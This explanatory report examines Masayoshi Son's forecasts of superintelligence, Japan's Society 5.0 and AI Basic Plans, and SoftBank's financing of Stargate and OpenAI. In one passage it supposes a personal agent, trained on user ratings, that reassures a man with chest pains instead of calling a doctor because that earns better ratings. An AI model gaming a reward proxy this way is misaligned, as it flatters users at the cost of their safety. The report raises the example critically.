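# Masayoshi Son's case for artificial superintelligence and Japan's Society 5.0

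## Masayoshi Son and the government's vision of Society 5.0

Masayoshi Son is a Japanese entrepreneur and investor who founded SoftBank in 1981 as a distributor of computer software and runs its parent company, SoftBank Group. The company moved into broadband and mobile phones, and Son became famous abroad for investing early in internet firms, especially the Chinese retailer Alibaba. In 2016 SoftBank bought the British chip designer Arm, and a year later it launched the Vision Fund, a technology fund of nearly $100 billion. Since 2023 Son has said that AI far beyond human intelligence is near, and he has directed the company towards building it, mainly through OpenAI and the Stargate data centre venture.

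Son's speeches repeatedly refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across almost all intellectual tasks, though Son's own definition has changed between speeches. ASI means AI far more intelligent than any human, and Son puts it at 10,000 times human intelligence. No agreed scale exists for checking such a multiple, so the number is best read as a claim that the gap would be very large.

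Japan's government has pursued its own vision of the future, Society 5.0, since 2016. The official case for it begins with a shortage of people. *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a Cabinet Office slide deck on the state of AI policy, reports that the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about a fifth in thirty years, a loss of some 15 million people. Business investment stayed flat over the same period, and real wages per person rose about 3%, against roughly 50% in the United States. Alongside these figures, the slides give an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working time, the equivalent of about 12 million workers.

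The strongest argument the documents support is that the labour shortage that holds back growth also closes rural clinics and ends bus services, so labour-saving technology can serve the economy and the public at once, and Japan has more reason than most countries to adopt it early. But saved labour helps people only if they keep a say in where it goes. A country could automate quickly and grow, yet still leave old people in remote areas stranded. The government therefore insists that the new society be "human-centred", meaning that technology should serve people's well-being and leave them central to decisions.

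### How Society 5.0 should work

The Cabinet Office's explanatory page, *Society 5.0*, presents Society 5.0 as the fifth stage of human history, after hunting society (1.0), agricultural society (2.0), industrial society (3.0) and the information society (4.0). The exact number of stages matters little to the argument, which rests on the difference between the fourth and fifth. In the information society, people look things up online and work out for themselves how to use what they find. In Society 5.0, sensors collect the data, AI analyses it, and the results return to the physical world as advice or as the action of a machine.

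The cabinet introduced Society 5.0 on 22 January 2016 in its fifth Science Basic Plan, the five-year plan for science, technology and innovation. It is defined as a "human-centered society" that reconciles economic development with solving social problems through "a highly integrated system of cyberspace and physical space".

In the sixth Science Basic Plan, of 26 March 2021, the cabinet kept that definition but reworded the goal. The country should be sustainable and resilient against threats and unpredictable events, it should keep its people safe, and individuals should be able to achieve well-being in their own ways. The cabinet wrote this a year into the Covid-19 pandemic, and the wording reflects this. It dropped economic development, which was half of the 2016 formula, and added individual well-being.

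The mechanism is a loop in which sensors and administrative records supply data about part of the physical world, such as a road network or a hospital. Engineers use the data to build a digital twin, a computer model that is continually updated to match the original. Planners then redesign the system inside the model, where mistakes do no harm, and apply the design they prefer to the physical world. The Cabinet Office wants a twin of "every element of society", including business and regional development. This is much harder than modelling a bridge, because a model of a town has to predict how residents will respond to changes as well as account for physics.

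The Cabinet Office wants the redesign process to include human-centred values and give individual citizens a central role in decision-making. That page does not specify a procedure for involving them, such as a vote, a panel of residents or a right to refuse.

A hypothetical example from transport can illustrate the gap, since the government has chosen transport as a field for AI use. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) lists it with elderly care among the fields in the July 2026 policy guidelines on using AI to cope with population decline.

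Suppose a hill town has 300 residents without a car, most of them over 75, and one minibus. A full loop takes 90 minutes, including 40 for the climb to two hamlets where only 12 of the 300 live. The town uses ticket records, road data and the clinic's appointment times to build a digital twin of the service. Someone who arrives at a stop at random waits half the interval between buses on average, or 45 minutes. Planners first use the twin to test dropping the hamlets. This shortens the loop to 50 minutes and the average wait to 25 for 288 people, but leaves the other 12 without a way to get to the doctor. The planners then test sending the bus uphill on only two of the day's ten loops, when residents there have booked it. The average wait in the town is then about 31 minutes.

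The twin can produce all of these numbers, but they don't settle whether twelve people's access to a clinic justifies taking six minutes of everyone else's time. If the planners tell the software to minimise the average wait, they have already decided against the hamlets. In a "human-centred" version of the exercise, the planners would put that choice to the residents before setting the target, then run the new timetable, collect the new ticket data and correct the model. Consulting residents first is the only distinctive part of the government's position, and the Cabinet Office describes it more vaguely than any other step.

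The 2016 plan also used the name "super smart society" for a society that supplies people with the goods and services they need, when they need them and in the right amount, whatever their age, sex, region or language. The minibus that comes when a resident books it would qualify. "Smart" is used as in "smart meter", and the scheme does not require any machine to be more intelligent than a person, so the phrase was not an early forecast of superintelligence, though readers who know Son's speeches may take it for one.

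### Principles, a law and a first plan

Society 5.0 set out a purpose for AI but few rules. On 29 March 2019, a government council on innovation strategy added some in the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which are not legally binding. The council derived seven principles from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability). The principles cover human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. Under the human-centred principle, AI must not infringe basic rights and should extend what people can do, and people should not become too dependent on it.

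The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 is also light. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, notes that the law has 28 articles and no penalties, and that only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. The law mostly organizes the government's own work on AI. It set up a strategic headquarters, which the prime minister heads and every cabinet member joins, and it requires the government to write an AI Basic Plan. The firm warns its clients that they still can't ignore the subject, because official guidelines cover what the law leaves open.

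The cabinet adopted the first such plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. In its subtitle, the Cabinet Office promises "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI", and the opening chapter sets the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. In its summary of the plan, the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) points to the limited use of AI in daily life and business and to growing delays in development and investment. In the December draft, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, officials concede that Japan has fallen behind even countries with smaller economies.

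That draft keeps the 2019 principles as the goal that innovation and risk control should together serve. Officials also promise to uphold a human-centred AI society that respects individual dignity, and to cultivate *ningenryoku*, roughly "human capability", so that people do not simply rely on AI or give way to it. They no longer use the name Society 5.0, and they do not mention AGI.

### Growth and security come first

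The larger change came on 27 March 2026 with the seventh Science Basic Plan. The plan's full text, the Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), describes the country the cabinet wants while keeping the existing Society 5.0 "in mind", and immediately turns to a "strong economy". It then defines the future society first as a prosperous and safe society with lasting growth and assured national security, and second as one in which each person can pursue well-being, with health and a sense of purpose.

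Well-being still has a place, but it is less prominent, and the meaning of security has changed. The cabinet wrote of the safety and security of the people in 2021 but of national security in 2026, with a footnote extending the term to defence, diplomacy, cyber, space, energy and food, among other fields. The OECD's *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, describes the same shift from the sixth plan, which stressed Society 5.0 as a social vision, to the seventh, which breaks from its predecessors by tying science to economic security and is more selective about international collaboration.

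One reason the government gives is the decline of Japanese research. Japan once ranked fourth in the world for highly cited research papers and now ranks thirteenth, and its spending on university research has hardly grown since 2000, while rivals have raised theirs. The government also cites the long contest between the United States and China, the war in Ukraine, American tariffs, and the fact that other governments now treat science as a branch of security policy. Ministers write that advanced science now strongly influences national security, giving the example of quantum computers that may one day break current encryption. In a later chapter, they add that civilian and military technology have become very hard to tell apart.

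Falling research rankings are a good argument for more money, but a much weaker one for bringing universities closer to the defence ministry. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced a five-year target of 60 trillion yen in government spending on research and development, or 180 trillion with the private sector included. The plan's case for closer defence ties rests on geopolitics and on the overlap between civilian and military technology. The cabinet wants universities, companies and national laboratories to develop "dual-use" technology together, and researchers to join the defence ministry's basic research without hesitation.

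Some of the older language remains. Ministers still describe introducing new technology as a matter of social consensus among citizens, industry, academia and government, and they still want the public to see the "light and shadow" of science. They raise both themes in their survey of present conditions and in the points to bear in mind when carrying out policy, but not in their two definitions of the future society.

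The AI Basic Plan went through its own revision a few months later. Prime Minister Takaichi had asked for one before the first version was in force. The Cabinet Office's discussion paper *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026) quotes her instruction of 19 December 2025 to add investment targets, institutional reform and a data strategy by the summer. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) also links the draft revision of 19 June to the speed of technical progress and to fears of cyberattacks, with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos in mind.

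The cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). The full text, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), does not contain the terms AGI, superintelligence or Society 5.0. In it, the cabinet again upholds "a human-centered AI society in which individual dignity is respected" and again cites the 2019 principles.

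Ministers describe AI as changing from a tool that helps to draft documents into one that can make and carry out decisions for whole organisations, and they note that "AI creating AI" has become possible. Yet they expect only a small economic effect. According to a footnote, faster adoption would add 0.2 percentage points to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Such a low forecast suggests that they do not share Son's expectation of machines 10,000 times as intelligent as people.

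The ruling Liberal Democratic Party uses the term AGI more readily than the cabinet does. In the party's April white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), its AI subcommittee quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind whom it credits with launching the term, as saying that today's changes are only the prologue to an enormous transformation. Ministers therefore probably knew about AGI but left it out because they saw no use for the word in a plan about labour shortages, factories and cyber defence.

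The meaning of "human-centred" is also less settled than it was. The government has committed to re-examining the 2019 principles and the division of roles between people and AI. The Cabinet Office lists three arrangements under discussion. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part in the task. With a "human on the loop", people design and monitor the process while AI does the work. With a "human in the lead", people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative. The plan's general position is that people should remain responsible for decisions.

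That is a weaker promise than a central role in making decisions. In the hill town, a human on the loop might be an official who approves an AI agent's timetables each month. The official would be answerable for the twelve people in the hamlets but might never have considered them.

Public objections to the new course have so far been more about how the government decides than about what it has decided. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in its *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026), a comment on the draft AI plan dated 23 June, that the government had allowed less than a week for responses. It argued that a plan to remake all of society around AI needs industry's cooperation, and asked for about a month. The federation was criticising the consultation, not defending Society 5.0, but its complaint bears on the role of people in decisions, which was always the least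 developed part of the old vision. People can't play a central role in a decision if they have only a few days to read the proposal. The federation added that officials had handled comments on their earlier AI guidelines in much the same way, and that it had complained then too.

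## Son's forecasts of superintelligence and his case for it

Ministers kept AGI out of their plans, but Son has predicted when it will arrive and has quickly brought the date closer. In February 2017 he told the Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona, that computers would pass human intelligence within 30 years (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). In October 2024 he told SoftBank World, the company's yearly conference for business customers, that he expected AGI in two or three years (Bloomberg, 2024, *SoftBank’s Son Sees AI Running Households in a Few Years*). *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son says human-level AI is a few years away* (Hemmadi, 2024) adds that Son expected AI to far surpass people within a decade, and notes that many in the field thought AGI would take much longer.

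Accounts of Son's October 2023 speech differ on when he expected AGI, but 2033 is better supported than 2030. Reuters reported that he expected AGI within ten years and ASI in twenty. AP quotes him directly as saying "in 10 years", and *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a school handout from Tokyo's Kita City that quotes the speech at length, gives the same figure. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) gives 2030 for AGI.

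SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024) is a full transcript of the June 2024 annual shareholder meeting. Son's two later annual messages are vaguer, and neither includes a date for AGI. In the June 2025 message, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, he looks ten years ahead to an industry with a few ASI leaders. In the 2026 message, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), he promises to bring ASI to life in his 70s, which run from 2027 to 2037.

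| Occasion | AGI | ASI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, February 2017 | Computers pass people within 30 years (by 2047) | Not mentioned, but 1,000 times the average IQ by the same date | Pressman |
| SoftBank World, October 2023 | Within 10 years (by 2033) | In 20 years (2043) | Reuters |
| Shareholder meeting, June 2024 | In 3–5 years (2027–2029) | In about 10 years (2034) | SoftBank Group |
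| SoftBank World, October 2024 | In 2–3 years (2026–2027) | Within a decade (by 2034) | Bloomberg; Hemmadi |
| Annual message, June 2025 | No date | ASI leaders produce value equal to 5% of world GDP in 10 years (2035) | SoftBank Group |
| Annual message, June 2026 | No date | In Son's 70s (2027–2037) | Son |

In the twelve months to October 2024, Son brought his forecast date for AGI forward by six or seven years. The one reason he gave shareholders was that his public figure of ten years had been modest and he had always privately expected AGI sooner. His written message of the same day, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024), still said only that AGI was "less than ten years" away.

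Son's definition of AGI had also become much less demanding. In October 2023 he said it would have ten times the intelligence of all humanity put together. Eight months later he described it as one to ten times as intelligent as a single person, with ten times meaning a genius. If intelligence could be added up across people, which is doubtful, the first AGI would match 80 billion people and the second at most ten. Even the ASI he described in 2024, at 10,000 times a person's intelligence, would fall short of the 2023 AGI by a factor of eight million. Son can't have meant the numbers that literally, but much of the apparent speed-up in his forecast comes from the easier definition. His definition of ASI may have changed in the same way. Kita City's account of the 2023 speech gives ASI 10,000 times the intelligence of all humanity, while Reuters reported the comparison only as "human intelligence".

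### The argument for superintelligence

Son begins by arguing that generative AI learns from data and draws its own inferences. He said this in 2023 to answer the old objection that people cannot make something smarter than themselves because they have to program it. He divides intelligence into hardware and learning. The hardware is neurons in animals and chips in AI, and companies can keep adding chips. In October 2024 he said that the human brain has about 100 trillion synaptic connections and that this number would not change in a thousand years. He said the parameters of AI models (their adjustable numbers, which he treats as the equivalent of synapses) were meanwhile growing "at a furious pace".

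Son rightly answers the objection by pointing out that chess and shogi programs beat the people who wrote them. A machine's ability isn't limited to that of its human makers. His comparison with synapses is much weaker. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, and a large model trained on poor data can do worse than a small one. More hardware makes greater intelligence possible, but we can't predict from it when that intelligence will arrive or how great it will be.

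Son argues that AI development should go beyond AGI. He told shareholders that if AI is only about as clever as people, "we don't need to change the way of living", in the English version that Verdict quotes. In his view, such AI would substitute for people but not solve their hardest problems. He says ASI would emerge when many AGIs connect like neurons and spur each other on, as human geniuses have done, but faster. It might then cure the cancer that killed his father, deflect an asteroid or stop a pandemic.

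This is the least convincing step. Human geniuses are rare, take twenty years to educate and need sleep, whereas a program of the same ability could be running in a million copies by the next morning. That would disrupt wages, science and warfare even if no copy were cleverer than Einstein. Son's account of how ASI arises also depends on AGIs working together faster than people can, so AGI can hardly leave society unchanged. In 2023 he said that AGI would transform every industry, education and the way people live, though he was then using the term for a far greater intelligence.

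He also applies the 10,000-fold multiple he uses for intelligence to results, saying that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and the same cut in deaths would leave about 120. Better driving could prevent most of those deaths, but a car still needs room to stop on ice, even with better software. Cancer research suits his argument better because lack of knowledge is much of the problem there.

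The rest of Son's case is a warning to Japanese companies. In October 2023 he showed an audience a picture of a goldfish and asked whether anyone could teach it "abc". He said a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person, so within twenty years people would be to AI what goldfish are to people. (A tenfold gap would be more like the one between people and monkeys.) Fortune reports that he asked, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" and likened refusing AI to refusing cars or electricity. Many Japanese firms had once ranked in the world's top ten by market value, before American companies embraced the internet more fully. He urged the audience not to let fear of data leaks lead them to repeat the mistake, and AP quotes him comparing those left behind to "an old, shuttered high street".

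Son's point about the internet is fair, and Cabinet Office officials made a similar admission about AI two years later. But the goldfish comparison supports it poorly. If ASI is to people as people are to goldfish, that includes the people at companies that buy it. Those companies gain on their rivals only as long as the AI takes orders from them, and the comparison suggests it would not. Son was also addressing the business customers of a group that sells AI services. He now insists that ASI will be "a tool, a colleague, and a partner", which is a different and more comforting picture.

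Son has also committed SoftBank to the forecast. At the June 2024 meeting he said that he was born to realise ASI, and Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reports that he called everything before it a "warm-up". Son told shareholders he had made the decision on 11 June 2023 and had then spent a year working out whether SoftBank could do it. He said confidently that he had solved the hardest part at four o'clock on the morning of the meeting, but he asked shareholders not to press him on how and gave them nothing they could check.

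Son's later messages are more specific about SoftBank's role. In 2025 he set the goal of becoming the world's leading "ASI platform provider", meaning a firm at the core of the industry, as Google and Apple are in theirs. In 2026 he said this would require AI models, chips, data centres with their power supply, and robots. OpenAI, in which SoftBank holds a large stake, is to provide the models.

### Would it be kind?

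A machine that much smarter than people would be safe to live with only if it were benevolent or people could control it. Son has mostly relied on benevolence. In an October 2024 speech reported by Bloomberg, he described AI that would shop for a household, tutor its children and call the doctor. He said personal agents could be designed to understand people's emotions and that their "greatest reward" would be the user's happiness.

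"Reward" here means the score that developers often give a model's behaviour during training, which strengthens whatever scores well. Nobody can measure happiness directly, so developers score a stand-in, such as a user's ratings. Suppose a man with chest pains hates doctors. An agent that calls one may save his life but get a bad rating, while an agent that tells him not to worry gets a good one, so training on ratings would favour the second.

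Even if an agent could measure happiness perfectly, it would serve only its user's happiness. Son expects these agents to negotiate prices with one another. The buyer's agent would try to make the buyer happy and the seller's agent the seller, and neither would have a reason to take third parties into account. His remark describes a decent aim for designers of personal assistants, but it gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would share that aim.

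In June 2024, a shareholder asked Son whether ASI could have aspirations of its own. Son answered that emotion is part of intellectual activity. He said that dogs and cats have feelings because they have neurons, that ASI will have far more of the equivalent, and that emotion at its highest becomes compassion. Another shareholder asked whether ASI could end war. Son thought it could, and said he was more afraid of a few particular people with nuclear weapons than of ASI. However, neurons also give dogs fear and aggression, and the people Son fears do not lack intelligence, so greater intelligence may not bring compassion.

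In the 2025 message he concedes that AI without empathy "could pose significant risks", but says he does not believe AI is "that foolish", because humanity created and nurtured it. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 argument that AI's human makers put no limit on how intelligent it could become, since he now assumes that they will determine how kind it is. A year later he says instead that ASI must be "guided by wisdom" and in harmony with human morality. This makes good conduct part of the definition of ASI, but a definition does not prevent someone from building an immensely capable system that lacks wisdom.

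By October 2026, Son was warning in Kyoto that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be extremely dangerous, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. That worry makes sense only if superintelligence would serve whoever controls it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence alone produces compassion.

### What "10,000 times" could mean

Son told shareholders that he had decided himself to define ASI as 10,000 times human intelligence, and that they would not find the figure on Wikipedia. He said 100 times would do just as well, since people would be equally outmatched. One shareholder asked in writing for the logic behind the figure, noting that computers already calculate more than 10,000 times faster than people. SoftBank Group included the question in its list of shareholders' questions, but Son did not take it up at the meeting. The only basis he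 has offered for the figure is his comparison of human and goldfish neurons.

Saying that one thing is 10,000 times another requires a scale with a true zero and equal units. Length has both, so ten metres is twice as long as five. Temperature in Celsius has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. IQ has neither. Test designers set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that 15 points make one standard deviation, so a score gives a person's rank among other people. Someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with 100.

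In Barcelona, Son forecast a machine with 1,000 times the average IQ, which would be a score of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above the mean. The IQ scale stops being meaningful far below that score. Fewer than one person in 70 billion should reach even 200, and only about eight billion people are alive.

Son told shareholders that ASI would be 10,000 times as clever as a person, rather than like 10,000 people. An AI's speed and the number of copies running at once can be multiplied, but Son's claim is about the quality of its intelligence. No test could show whether the right number was 10,000 or 100.

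### How far AI had come by late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides the closest thing to a usable scale. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) puts this at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on mostly software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

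Time has a true zero, so a 10,000-fold increase in task length is meaningful. It would take about 13.3 doublings, or four years at the current pace, and arrive around the end of 2030. Models would then complete half of all tasks that take a person 270,000 hours, or about 135 working years. That is earlier than Son's date for ASI. However, the multiple compares a future model with a present one, not with a person, because human working time is the unit of measurement. METR also could not test the result, since no one can spend 135 years on a task.

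Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equal about four months of progress. The index has no true zero, so the ratio of two scores doesn't measure how many times as intelligent one model is as another.

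On these measures, Son's AGI dates look much better than forecasts that AGI was decades away. His October 2024 forecast runs from October 2026 to October 2027, and his June 2024 forecast runs to mid-2029. If METR's trend holds, the time horizon will be about five working weeks by October 2027 and about five working years by mid-2029.

AGI in Son's later sense still had not arrived in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. AI was roughly like a brilliant programmer with those habits. On this evidence, 2027 to 2029 is a reasonable forecast for AGI in the later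 sense. The evidence does not help assess Son's 2023 definition of AGI, ten times the intelligence of all humanity, for which no measure exists.

### A fifth of the world economy

Since the summer of 2026 Son has talked less about dates for AGI and more about money. At the shareholder meeting in June he predicted that superintelligence would eventually add at least 10% to world GDP (The Next Web, *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’*, 2026). Three weeks later, at SoftBank World, he said that in 2040 about 20% of world GDP "will be replaced by AI-related industries" (quoted in Newsday, 2026). In Kyoto in October he said the share would be at least 20%, or $46 trillion.

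The 10% is extra output, which would raise growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year if it arrived by 2040. The 20% is a share of total output, which AI-related industries could reach by taking business from others, even if the total stayed the same. Robots doing a fifth of the world's existing work would be enough to reach it.

If $46 trillion is a fifth of the world economy in 2040, the whole economy will be $230 trillion. Today it is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. Reaching $230 trillion in 14 years would take growth of (230/120)^(1/14) − 1, or about 4.8% a year.

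How bold Son's forecast is depends on whether it includes inflation. World Bank figures show world output rising from about $34 trillion in 2000 to about $111 trillion in 2024, or 5% a year in current dollars. If Son's $230 trillion also includes inflation, he expects output to grow no faster than before. If he means today's prices, growth would have to reach 4.8% a year after inflation, compared with about 3% in recent years, and by 2040 the world would be about a quarter richer than on its present course.

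The first reading is more likely. In the 2025 message Son valued 5% of world GDP in ten years' time at ¥1,300 trillion. At the exchange rate he used, that implies a world economy of about $180 trillion in 2035. Growing from that to $230 trillion in 2040 again takes growth of 5% a year. SoftBank bases the earlier estimate on World Bank data, so its staff have probably just extended the old trend and assigned a fifth of the result to AI.

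Son's figures imply that the world economy will still be growing in 2040 at the rate of recent decades. That makes his economic forecast easier to believe, but it is hard to reconcile with his other claims. He expects machines 10,000 times as intelligent as people by about 2034, able to defeat cancer and take over most physical work. GDP misses a good deal, and a very cheap cure for cancer would barely register in it. Son also says "at least" and calls 2040 only the beginning. Even so, an investor who believed in the ASI Son describes in his speeches would expect a much larger number.

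Son also uses the forecast to answer talk of a bubble, which he called "absurd" in July 2026. AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that he expects AI to need US$5 trillion of investment a year by 2040. That is about 2% of his projected world economy and a ninth of his projected AI output, so his figures are at least consistent with each other. But people who buy in too early can be ruined even if the industry grows as large as its backers hope. Son likes to compare AI with the early internet, which did change the world, but SoftBank's shares lost roughly 90% of their value within a year of their peak in February 2000.

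## Stargate and SoftBank's investment in OpenAI

SoftBank first bought OpenAI shares in September 2024, three months after Son told shareholders that he was born to realise ASI. He made a much larger pledge on 21 January 2025, when he and his partners announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. SoftBank Group's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, said that Stargate "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately.

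Stargate's first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and Son became chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners.

The partners justified the project mostly by its benefits to the United States. They promised American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of American jobs, and a strategic capability to protect "the national security of America and its allies". They mentioned AGI only near the end of their joint statement, as something to develop for the benefit of all humanity. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Son called the moment "the beginning of our golden age" at the White House. It also reports that he promised the $500 billion within five years, a year longer than in the joint statement.

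SoftBank's financial responsibility for Stargate can't have meant paying for all of it. According to Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026), SoftBank was a 30 trillion yen (about $190 billion) company in October 2026. Stargate's full budget is more than two and a half times that, so Son would have had to raise most of it from lenders and other investors.

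### What Stargate has built

The partners announced five more sites in September 2025, in SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center*. They said Stargate now had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years. OpenAI was already running some early work at the first campus, in Abilene, Texas. But the developer Crusoe was building that campus and Oracle was supplying the computers, so we can infer little from it about what SoftBank has paid.

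At an even pace, the partners would have spent about $230 billion on Stargate by November 2026. Spending on that scale can't be confirmed from their announcements, which list sites and planned gigawatts, because planned capacity costs nothing until someone orders the equipment.

In November 2026 SoftBank booked a $3.7 billion loss on power-generation equipment for American AI data centres, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that SoftBank had reserved far more power-plant turbines than it could use. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure items in short supply and now had to reassess whether it had chosen the best ones. SoftBank gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the loss relates to Stargate. Still, the loss suggests that Son was committing money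 before his engineers knew what they needed.

Adding Stargate's budget to the money SoftBank has put into OpenAI would also be a mistake, because it could count the same money twice. OpenAI is a shareholder in Stargate and spends heavily on computing, so it may use money from SoftBank's share purchases to invest in Stargate.

### Buying 13% of OpenAI

SoftBank's purchases of OpenAI shares are much better documented. SoftBank made them through Vision Fund 2, the successor to its 2017 technology fund. The largest early purchase was SoftBank's $30 billion share of a $41 billion deal. Outlook Business' *SoftBank Completes $41 Bn OpenAI Investment, Takes Roughly 11% Stake* notes that the other $11 billion came from co-investors. SoftBank's other purchases since September 2024 came to about $4.6 billion.

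On 27 February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI in three equal instalments. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) gives the schedule and the expected final stake of about 13%. SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI was $54.6 billion at the end of September, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026), and the October payment brought it to $64.6 billion.

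| Date | Payment | Total paid | Approximate stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to February 2026 | $34.6 billion | $34.6 billion | 11% |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | $44.6 billion | |
| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | $54.6 billion | |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | $64.6 billion | 13% |

SoftBank's $30 billion investment in 2026 nearly doubled its total spending on OpenAI but raised its stake only from 11% to 13%. The share price had risen, and other investors bought new shares in the same round, which diluted SoftBank's existing stake. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, so SoftBank's 11% was worth about $80 billion. The new investment brought its holding to about $110 billion, which at 13% of the company implies that OpenAI was worth about $850 billion after the round.

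SoftBank paid $64.6 billion across all its purchases for 13% of OpenAI, at an average valuation of about $497 billion (64.6 / 0.13).

OpenAI's latest valuation is two and a half times that. In November 2026 it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A 13% stake at that price is worth about $162 billion, a paper gain of nearly $98 billion. SoftBank also took part in this round, so its total investment now exceeds $64.6 billion, but Reuters doesn't report how much it contributed.

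That gain is based on a valuation at which investors bought less than 1% of OpenAI. The company had wanted to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $250 billion higher than the one it got. That difference is worth about $32 billion to SoftBank, or half of what it had paid by October.

OpenAI would have to lose about 60% of its value before SoftBank's whole stake was worth less than it cost. The shares SoftBank bought in 2026, largely with borrowed money, would fall below their purchase price if OpenAI's value dropped by only about a third, to $850 billion.

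### The debt behind the stake

SoftBank paid for some of Son's earlier AI investments by selling its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion, as Fortune (2026) reports, and selling shares in the phone company T-Mobile US. In 2026 it borrowed instead. Alex Clavel, who runs the SoftBank unit that manages the Vision Funds, told Reuters that SoftBank did not want to sell assets it expected to keep rising in value.

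SoftBank funded the April payment entirely from a bridge facility, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term financing. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records the $10 billion of borrowing, and its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) records another $10 billion for the July payment. The yen fell between the two payments, so the second $10 billion cost 2.4% more in yen.

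SoftBank then had to replace the bridge loan. It tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, but the talks stalled. The talks reopened in July only after SoftBank offered the banks a corporate guarantee, according to *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). With a guarantee, banks can pursue SoftBank itself if the shares don't cover the debt. Lenders were apparently reluctant to rely on the shares alone, even though investors valued OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars.

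Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that SoftBank arranged a separate two-year loan of $11.87 billion from about 20 banks in September. The same month, SoftBank sold a record amount of junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. KSL's *Softbank Group launches over $10 billion in bonds for OpenAI investment* describes the term sheet for $10 billion and €1 billion of unsecured notes, which are not backed by specific assets.

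Reuters reported that SoftBank sold $11 billion of bonds, with the highest interest rate, 9.75%, on a bond maturing in 2034. At that rate, interest on the full amount would be just under $1.1 billion a year. A month earlier, Google's parent, Alphabet, had borrowed for a similar period at 5.2%, which would bring the interest to about $570 million. SoftBank is paying up to half a billion dollars a year more than it would at Alphabet's rate because investors think it is more likely to default.

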